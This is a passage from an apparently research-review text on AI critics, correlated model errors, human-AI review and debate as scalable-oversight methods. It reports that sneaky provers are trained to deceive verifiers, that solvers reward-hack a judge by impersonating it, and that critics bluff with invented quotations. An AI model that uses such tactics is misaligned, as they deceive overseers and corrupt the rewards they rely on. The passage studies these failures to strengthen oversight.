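| ProcessBench | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| DeltaBench | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% |

All three tests use human labels, so the gains do not just reflect success against the opponent. But on DeltaBench, which contains long solutions from reasoning models, the critic caught fewer errors after the game, with recall falling from 64.0% to 52.8%. It also raised fewer false alarms, as the share of correct steps it approved rose from 45.9% to 68.2%. On PRM800K, both figures improved.

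Training the critic against an adapting opponent also helped less than the averages suggest. Of the 6.9 points gained on ProcessBench, 6.0 came in the first round, when the model that planted errors had learned only by imitating examples and had not yet played against the critic. Most of the improvement therefore came from reinforcement learning on planted errors, before the opponent had begun to adapt.

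In the second round, the improved opponent fooled the improved critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on these one-sided games lowered the critic's score from 76.8% to 72.0%, nearly erasing the earlier gain. Chen and colleagues then matched the improved opponent with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Retraining the original critic on the games from both rounds produced the 77.7% in the table. The critic evidently gained more from facing an opponent that won fairly often than from simply facing the latest one.

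### Can a small critic keep up?

The relative size of the two models also matters, but the evidence conflicts. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a generator to write training data in the style of Qwen models' reasoning, and a critic to distinguish it from real Qwen reasoning. Wang first tried a critic smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps it had "fitted shortcuts", meaning it scored well on pairs held back for testing but gave the generator nothing to learn from. Wang therefore made the critic at least as large as the generator.

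Kirchner and colleagues found that verifiers with between 1/1,000 and about 1/60 of the prover's computation worked well. A verifier with 1/10,000 made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust over the training rounds. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, but they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

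The difference may lie in what the critics had to learn. TraceForge's critic judged whether text looked authentic, not whether it was correct, so any harmless quirk was enough to give generated text away. The verifier in the prover-verifier game learned from known answers and saw both right and wrong solutions from the same prover. But Kirchner and colleagues seem to have met the same problem when they tried an alternative reward. They think the helpful and sneaky solutions developed distinct styles, which let the verifier separate them without checking the mathematics. The more general danger is probably that the critic can rely on superficial clues, not that it is too small. TraceForge gives no measurements for its failed critic, so its account of the failure is one researcher's observation.

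TraceForge also reports a sign of over-optimisation. An independent judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, estimated how likely each piece of reasoning was to be real. It gave real Qwen reasoning an average of 0.66, and the generator's output 0.68 after five rounds against the critic. When the critic picked the best of four attempts, the average rose to 0.82. Text that scores higher than real reasoning exaggerates the features the judge associates with authenticity.

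### Is an opponent worth having?

A generator trained against a critic searches for the critic's weaknesses and adapts as the critic improves, unlike a fixed set of planted errors. It also saves the cost of hiring contractors to plant errors. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that their sneaky prover could produce subtle errors for training critics like CriticGPT. Debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge, gives each model a similar incentive to expose the other's faults.

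In practice, such games can be unstable, as the second round of SPC was. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator against a reward model and shows that the training converges under a particular optimiser with added regularisation, but leaves stability at large scale for further study. Another risk is mode collapse, in which the generator keeps producing a few similar examples that beat the critic. *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports stable training and no obvious mode collapse, but its training also penalised the generator for examples that were too similar, and the finding covers only the rounds examined. Careful design seems able to reduce instability, at least in small experiments.

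Shared errors are harder to deal with. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that evaluators and generators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Opposed rewards help only with errors that the oracle can detect. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, so the verifier learned to accept bad reasoning that reached the right answer. In SPC, an altered step was never used in the game as an error if the other model could still recover from it.

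The function that should open files only in "/safedir" shows how this happens. If no test checks access to a neighbouring folder, the faulty program counts as correct. The helpful prover earns reward for writing it, the sneaky prover loses reward for it, and the verifier learns to approve it. More rounds of training strengthen the mistake, because even the sneaky prover, which is trained to deceive the verifier, gets no reward for exploiting this bug.

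When a judge model replaces the oracle, the reward depends on how reliable the judge is. In the study of co-evolving writing critics, Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 revisions that gpt-oss-120B had scored, and the two models chose the same best candidate for 89.5% of prompts. The reward therefore depends little on one model's preferences, but two judges can also agree because they overlook the same flaw. A critic's rising success against its own generator can likewise hide flaws that both models miss, so the human labels in SPC's tests and the separate attackers in the prover-verifier experiments are more informative than the game scores.

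## Do critics miss the same errors as the models they check?

When a critic approves an answer, the answer may be correct, or the critic may have missed the same error as the generator. The approval alone doesn't show which. Shared blind spots have at least three causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Knowledge, training and authorship

CriticGPT's suggested repair for a function that should open files only in "/safedir" missed symbolic links. If neither the generator nor the critic has learned that Python's absolute-path function doesn't follow these links, both will accept the repair. Prompting either model to check again will not help, because both lack the knowledge needed to find the error.

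The original bug, comparing the first characters of two paths, also occurs in real software. Two models trained on the same public code may both learn the bug from it and therefore fail to recognize it as an error.

Finally, a model may miss the comparison in a program it has just written but flag it in someone else's. In that case, the cause is authorship rather than a lack of knowledge.

These causes are hard to tell apart in practice, because an error that a critic misses in its own model's output may be hard for every model to detect.

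### What correlation costs

Suppose that one checker misses 20% of errors and another misses 30%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of errors. If they tend to miss the same errors, the figure is higher. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses:

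both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For miss rates of 20% and 30%, the square root is 0.183, which gives:

| Correlation | Errors both miss | Share of the better checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 10.6% | 47% |
| 0.50 | 15.2% | 24% |
| 0.76 (the maximum) | 20.0% | 0% |

The better checker misses 20% of errors, so the two checkers cannot both miss more than that. Even at a correlation of 0.25, the second checker catches fewer than half of the errors that the better one misses.

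The formula describes two checkers reading the same errors, but a generator also determines which errors there are to find. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) adapts an older model of software failures to this case. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The generator makes an error on 2% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hard ones, while the critic misses 10% of errors on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones. If researchers plant errors evenly across the tasks, the critic misses 30% of them. But 90% of the generator's own errors are on hard tasks, so the critic misses 46% of those errors overall.

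Ghanem proposes the ratio of these two miss rates, here about 1.5, as a measure of dependence. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two models fail independently. The ratio can exceed 1 even if the models are unrelated, because both may find the same tasks hard. Ghanem cites an earlier experiment that found the same effect in people's work, where 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

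### Do different models make similar mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

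Models from the same developer agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the other leaderboard. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy, even if they came from different developers.

Random choice is a lenient baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models answered 160 of a test's more than 12,000 questions "incorrectly", and it attributes some of the agreement on wrong answers to flaws in the test itself.

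Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Take two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 14.7 / 34.7 = 0.42. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

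Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a preliminary analysis of why, the researchers found that this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and that mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the cause is similar training more than missing knowledge.

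Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-form answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%.

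Kim and colleagues show how this happens when a judge effectively uses its own answers as the answer key. It marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates weaker models. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers as wrong on questions it would have got wrong itself.

### Do more checkers solve the problem?

If two checkers share blind spots, a developer might add seven more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

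effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With a correlation of φ = 0.39 between their errors, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

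Kohli attributes only 7% of the panel's shortfall to difficult items, or 13.5% with a finer breakdown. However, this analysis counts an item as difficult if people disagreed about it, and an item that people find obvious may still be hard for every model. About half of the judges' unanimous errors were false reports of a contradiction, which could reflect a shared interpretation of that label as much as a shared gap in reasoning.

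Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All of the models failed on 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%. This suggests that correlations between pairs understate how often an entire group fails together, so a large panel may add less than its developers expect. However, 17 problems is a small sample, and a faulty answer key could account for some of the failures.

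### Do critics from another family help?

Developers often try to avoid shared errors by choosing a critic from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They had pairs of models assess the same true and false claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. For the family comparison, they used probes of the models' activations instead of the models' stated answers.

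| Probe type | Pairing | Correlation of errors | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Mixing model families reliably lowered the correlation but barely changed how many errors the models shared. One reason is that two families each contained only one model, which was less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left out those two models, mixing families still lowered shared errors by at most one percentage point.

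This follows from the formula. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest would occur even if the models failed independently. In the earlier example with miss rates of 20% and 30%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 12.6% to 10.8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving the second checker's miss rate to 15% reduces them to 8.1%. If the correlation falls to 0.26 but the second checker misses 40% of errors, joint misses rise to 13.1%. Replacing a good critic with a less accurate one from another family can therefore increase the share of errors that both models miss.

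The models in this study assessed fixed claims rather than criticising each other's writing. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) more strongly supports mixing model families when models check full solutions. Verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family than from other families, and strong reasoning models gained most from being checked by another family. This gain shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike.

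These results are compatible, because pairs differ greatly. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Model family is a weak guide to which pairs will work, so a developer needs to measure each pair. Measuring normally requires labelled errors, but some shared errors can be found without labels. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error. This check misses shared errors when the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

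### Does a model overlook errors in its own text?

To isolate the effect of authorship, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave models the same errors and changed only who appeared to have made them. It tested 14 open models that answered without extended reasoning, placing each error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then letting the model continue. In one example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when the user wrote it, but ended its answer without correcting the claim when the same words appeared as its own.

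The test covered trivial questions, school mathematics and harder mathematics, and the blind spot is:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own answer / accuracy after the same error from the user)

A model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors but only 15% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The 14 models averaged 64.5%. The models could correct many of these errors, but usually did not when they appeared in their own answers.

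Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. Qwen3-14B's average accuracy with reasoning mode off rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above its score with reasoning mode on. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In five ordinary instruction datasets, the median example contained no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

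The 64.5% figure is for planted errors in a controlled test, and the effect on natural errors was much smaller. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as part of the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's.

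This blind spot is also less of a problem for a separate critic than for a model that has to notice a mistake while it is still writing. The critic receives the answer in a message, with instructions to examine it, which is close to the condition in which Tsui's models did well.

### Do critics judge their own model's work worse?

Even in a separate conversation, a critic can be worse at judging answers from its own model than answers from other models. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests critics on 3,872 chains of reasoning about sound recordings, in which annotators marked every wrong step. Of the six models compared, four were worse at judging their own reasoning than that of the others. The gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the two best open critics in the test.

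Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model may be less able to reject its own flawed assumptions. But these two models were also among the strongest generators. A strong generator's remaining errors may be too subtle for any critic to catch, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

On *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of hard mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worse at catching errors in Gemini's solutions than in any other model's. Gemini's difficulty with its own solutions therefore seems to come at least partly from how hard the errors are to catch, and not just from blindness to its own mistakes.

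A model's own mistakes are also harder for it to recognise than other wrong answers, whoever appears to have written them. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports how well a model recognised different kinds of wrong answers, on a scale where 0 means guessing. The model scored 1.78 on its own wrong answers, 2.57 on plausible ones by GPT-4o and 5.08 on answers to unrelated questions. This would be expected if a model's mistakes are the wrong answers it rates as most plausible.

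The same reasoning may apply to medical images. According to *Verification Mirage* (2026), verifiers favoured their own answers over other models' answers, especially when their own answers were wrong. Models would show this difference if they misread a scan the same way when answering and when checking, but not if they only had a general preference for their own answers.

### How much does self-preference matter?

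Many studies report self-preference, meaning that a judge model scores its own answers higher than other models' answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that the judge's own answers may actually be better, so it compares the judge's scores with independent judgements of quality. If a judge gives its own essay 8 out of 10 and another model's essay 6, and an independent assessor gives the same scores, there is no bias.

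Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that much of capable models' preference for their own answers is justified because those answers are better. Judges favour their own worse answers mainly on questions they got wrong. Stronger models make fewer such mistakes but favour their own answer more strongly when they do. This harmful preference shrank when judges reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

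Some bias depends on authorship alone. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. But the effect seems to depend on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found that four models showed little or no resistance to corrections to their own drafts when a program had confirmed that the corrections were right. Self-preference is probably a bigger problem for a judge that rates overall quality than for a critic whose objections somebody can check.

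### A test of a second reviewer

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared several of these remedies. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces, a mix of code modules, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Five errors were planted in each, 150 in total. The reviewers were Opus 4.6 in the original conversation, Opus 4.6 in a new conversation, and three models from other developers. A program matched each review's short list of findings to the planted errors.

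The main comparison allowed two reviews of each piece:

| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two by the same model, each in a fresh conversation | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by the same model and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

In the mixed pair, the same-model review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Neither found the other 65. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed about 54. By the formula given earlier, the correlation between their misses was about 0.31, so the two reviewers tended to miss the same errors even though they came from different developers.

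The 14-point gain is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that using a different model helped, because GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where both of GPT-5.4's reviews succeeded, those two reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. That 4-point difference could be due to chance. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, also from another developer, did no better alone than the original model.

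Song acknowledges other problems. The same-model reviews have no raw output to check them against. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The three fresh-conversation runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses one of the more favourable combinations. The matching program could credit a reviewer for naming the right line without understanding the error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It also compared findings with descriptions in Korean, but many of the same-model reviews were in English, so it may have missed some of their matches.

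Another limitation is that, according to Song's logs, the model that wrote the work also planted the errors on purpose. These errors may not resemble the mistakes it makes unknowingly, which are the ones critics are most likely to share.

### Which remedies address which causes?

| Remedy | Missing knowledge | Similar training | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | No | No | Yes |
| Critic from another family | Only if it knows more | Partly | Yes |
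| Tools that execute code | Yes, where the tests reach | Yes, unless a similar model chooses the tests | Yes, with the same exception |
| Different training data | If the data supply it | In principle | If the data include corrections |

Moving the review to a fresh conversation is easy, but Song's results suggest that this alone doesn't help much. On a combined score for precision and recall, the same model scored 28.6% in a fresh conversation and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could be chance. It found largely the same errors in both. Asking for a second review in the original conversation did lower the score, to 21.7%.

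A critic from another model family did not write the output it reviews, and some of its training differs, but different developers still use much of the same public text and code. How much such a critic helps also depends on what it reviews. In Song's experiment, the same model in a fresh conversation did best on code, at 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 did much better, at 42.1% against 24.5%. These comparisons are small, and Song did not test them for significance.

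Running code gives evidence that doesn't depend on either model's judgment, but someone still has to think of the right test, such as trying a neighbouring folder. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes earlier research in which tests written by language models concentrated on the kinds of errors models make and neglected the more varied errors of human programmers. A model that overlooks a case when writing a program may overlook it again when writing the tests.

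Fixed tools such as the code scanner CodeQL avoid this problem for the faults they cover, because people wrote their rules in advance. A formal proof also avoids it for the properties it covers. As Ghanem notes, neither helps if the specification is wrong. For example, faulty code can satisfy a specification that doesn't forbid access to neighbouring folders.

Using different training data would be the most direct remedy for similar training, but it is the least tested. Goel and colleagues say that a causal test would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Their early results suggest that changing the architecture may not be enough.

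### Has critic training reduced shared errors?

The training experiments described so far measured whether a critic found more errors or led to better revisions. None measured whether the errors it still missed overlapped less with those the generator missed.

CriticGPT's training came closest to addressing the problem. Contractors planted bugs designed to get past an existing critic, so their ratings could reward a critic for catching bugs that a closely related model tends to miss. But a person had already caught every naturally occurring bug in the evaluation, so the results can't show whether CriticGPT can catch bugs that everybody had missed.

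Tsui's fine-tuning experiment shows that training can reduce how much a model's ability to correct an answer depends on whether it wrote that answer. However, Tsui trained the model to correct its own answers, not to criticise another model's. A critic trained against an oracle or another model's labels can learn only about errors that the oracle or labelling model detects.

A direct test would use Ghanem's ratio to compare how often a critic misses its generator's errors with how often it misses equally difficult errors from other sources, both before and after training. If training reduced both rates by the same proportion, the critic would be more accurate but no more independent of the generator.

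When Gorbett and colleagues replaced models' stated verdicts with mass-mean probes, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Their errors were at least as correlated as before, so the entire improvement came from greater accuracy. Critic training could reduce shared errors in the same way, even if it never makes critics more independent.

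## Do people judge AI work better with AI help?

People could be better second checkers than another model, because their mistakes differ more from a model's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. This advantage lasts only if people still use their own judgement after reading an AI's output.

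### Flaws found and verdicts reached

AI help can lead people to find more flaws without making their final verdicts more accurate overall. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 programs, half of them faulty. Alone, the reviewer rejects 30 of the faulty programs and 5 of the sound ones, so 75 verdicts are right. With a critic, the reviewer rejects 40 faulty programs, but also believes some false alarms and rejects 15 sound ones. The reviewer catches a third more faulty programs than before but still gets 75 verdicts right.

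OpenAI's 2022 and 2024 experiments mostly measured the flaws people found. Neither project showed a clear gain from the model's critiques when people chose the better of two answers.

### Help that passes on the model's mistakes

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, using 416 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. For some questions, participants judged whether a household robot should refuse a plan, whether an AI's last message was deceptive, or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously. Other questions covered facts, cultural knowledge, logic puzzles, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers chose tasks that are still hard for models, and took the most common answer among three people as the human verdict.

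They tested two kinds of help. In one, Claude Sonnet gave its three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason but no confidence level. In the other, Gemini split the question into sub-questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person, who could also edit Gemini's answers. In practice, people had little left to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the sub-questions.

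| Questions | No help | Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong on its own | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Those Gemini got wrong on its own | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

The changes in the top row are small because two larger ones nearly cancel. On questions that Sonnet got right, people with its candidate answers did 7.3 points better. Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, so this added about 4.8 points to overall accuracy. On the questions it got wrong, people did 16.1 points worse, which subtracted about 5.6 points. The share of all questions on which people could have corrected Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%. This drop is more worrying for oversight, because people add nothing when they only agree with the model.

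Results varied widely by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a set of questions about bias and fairness. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 6.2 points on spotting deception and by 26.3 points on factual questions meant for web search. The assistants could not search the web, so poor advice probably caused some of the drop on the factual questions. People also approved more of the unsafe robot plans with either kind of help. Accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

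Showing people alternatives did not stop them from being misled by Sonnet's top answer, even though they did not know which answer that was. When the top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people picking from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about preferred replies. Picking at random from three candidates would have been right about 33% of the time.

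In one example, two replies to a question about music and hormones were nearly identical, but one ended with a question about a film the user had watched. The user and all three unaided raters preferred that reply. Sonnet's reasons described the film question as out of place, and Gemini's subtasks marked it as an irrelevant or invented reference. All six assisted raters chose the other reply. They could not check these plausible objections because the researchers had left out the earlier conversation, which may well have mentioned the film.

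These comparisons do not establish what the help caused, because Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of random assignment. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without help. Each kind of help came from a single model, so the effect of the kind of help cannot be separated from the effect of the model. Neither assistant was trained as a critic or asked to find faults in a given answer, so a good critic might do better.

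### Help that saves work

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had found a more favourable result in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026). They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on 122 questions where the model had little confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. People gained mostly by adopting correct suggestions, and bad suggestions could do little harm because people were so often wrong without help.

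Splitting questions into subtasks raised scores by 25 points on questions about long passages but did not improve deception detection. The model wrote subtasks about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the AI in it was acting suspiciously. A critique can fail in the same way if its remarks are true but irrelevant to the verdict.

The best evidence that AI help can improve people's verdicts comes from a July 2026 legal study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues. When a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the creditor by default after checking the paperwork. The study randomly assigned 66 law students to check such cases with or without an AI assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, averaging about 55 pages each, against seven legal requirements. The assistant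 marked each requirement as satisfied or not, and linked its explanation to quotes and tables in the case files.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it and took 25.9% less time per requirement. One requirement was that the files support the claimed balance of the debt, and in 14 of 204 reviews they did not. The reported rates imply that unaided students caught 11 of these 14 defects and wrongly rejected about 26 sound cases, while students with the assistant caught 12 and wrongly rejected about 9. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, the reverse of the example with the 100 programs.

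The students accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant working alone, though these differences could be due to chance.

### What makes the difference?

The law students saw the AI's verdict on every requirement, so a verdict does not always do harm. But they had the advantage of being able to open the cited passage and check whether it supported the recommendation, which is much quicker than searching 55 pages. Their assistant was also more accurate. It was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, while the models used by Shi and colleagues were wrong on about a third of questions and gave reasons that were often hard to check. Because the studies differ in both the AI's accuracy and how easily people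 could check it, we cannot tell which matters more.

A randomised experiment isolates the effect of how the AI presents its advice. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal social media posts and pick the provision of German law that each post broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one recommended provision with a reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, without the AI recommending one. Everyone with help judged one post where the AI was right and one where the researchers had made it favour a wrong provision.

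| AI advice | One recommendation | Arguments for and against several options |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 86.7% correct | 82.0% correct |
| Wrong | 46.0% correct | 74.0% correct |

Seeing arguments on both sides protected people well from the AI's errors, even though the wrong provision had the stronger supporting arguments. The drawbacks were small. People took a median of 236 seconds instead of 204 when the AI was right, and the 4.7-point drop in accuracy could be chance. However, many of the less relevant provisions had only placeholder text, which may have made the serious options easier to spot.

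Taken at face value, these rates imply that a single recommendation and arguments on both sides work equally well when the AI is right 86% of the time (the share *a* at which 4.7*a* = 28(1 − *a*)). People reach more correct verdicts with arguments on both sides if the AI is less reliable than that, and with a single recommendation if it is more reliable. The legal assistant was above this threshold on every requirement, and Shi and colleagues' models were far below it. The exact threshold will differ between tasks, but it suggests that the studies may be consistent despite their apparent conflict.

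### One-sided advice and debate

When a model critiques an answer, only the reader can catch a false objection. Debate adds an opposing model with an incentive to catch it. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers over several rounds, and then a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The idea dates from 2018 and rests on the hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

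Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. In most experiments, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

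*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results for debate, which were mixed. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. In 2023, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see. A 2024 study found that without hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. So some of debate's early success probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked.

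*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs, using claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims 6.9% more accurately after a debate and 1.3% less accurately after a consultancy. Sceptics had more beliefs to correct, but debate's advantage was only 4.7% among them, compared with 15.2% among people with mainstream views.

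Carro and colleagues published the newest human experiment in October 2026. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft policy in the 1970s, and the researchers selected participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. People in the debate group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

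This result supports debate, but less strongly than the 16-point rise suggests. The debate group happened to start below 50%, so even random guessing on the second try would have raised its score. The debate group had 92 people and the consultancy group had 80, and chance alone could produce the gap of about 9 points between their final scores in groups of this size.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline because it assigns the consultant the wrong side half the time, which nobody would deliberately do with a critic. Debate can therefore be better than consultancy without being better than a good critique.

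### When does a reply help the judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests this more directly, with models as judges. One model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In some runs, the first model and the critic then replied to each other. Neither model had to argue against its own assessment of the answer.

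Adding the critic raised a combined score for recognising correct and incorrect solutions by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, mainly because the judge became less likely to approve wrong solutions. The replies added no measurable improvement, and judges in these three pairings reached the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique produced almost all of the improvement and took less computation than a critique with replies.

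In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking when there was a critic. The judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was only a solver, and in 16% to 31% when there was also a critic. It treated the critique as testimony to summarise, much as people do when they rely too heavily on advice.

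A reply can matter more when the judge is too weak to check the critique. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker, fixed judge supplied the reward. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the known answers gave 77.3% accuracy.

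Letting the solver reply to the critique made no difference with the ordinary judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with a single critique. The replies were poorly argued, relying on capital letters and accusations.

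The critic also needed a word limit, because in early runs without one it won almost every round by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

AI advisers may not need to argue opposing sides to help a judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advising models worked together to resolve their disagreement, and the judge's verdicts were more accurate than with debate in 10 of 12 conditions.

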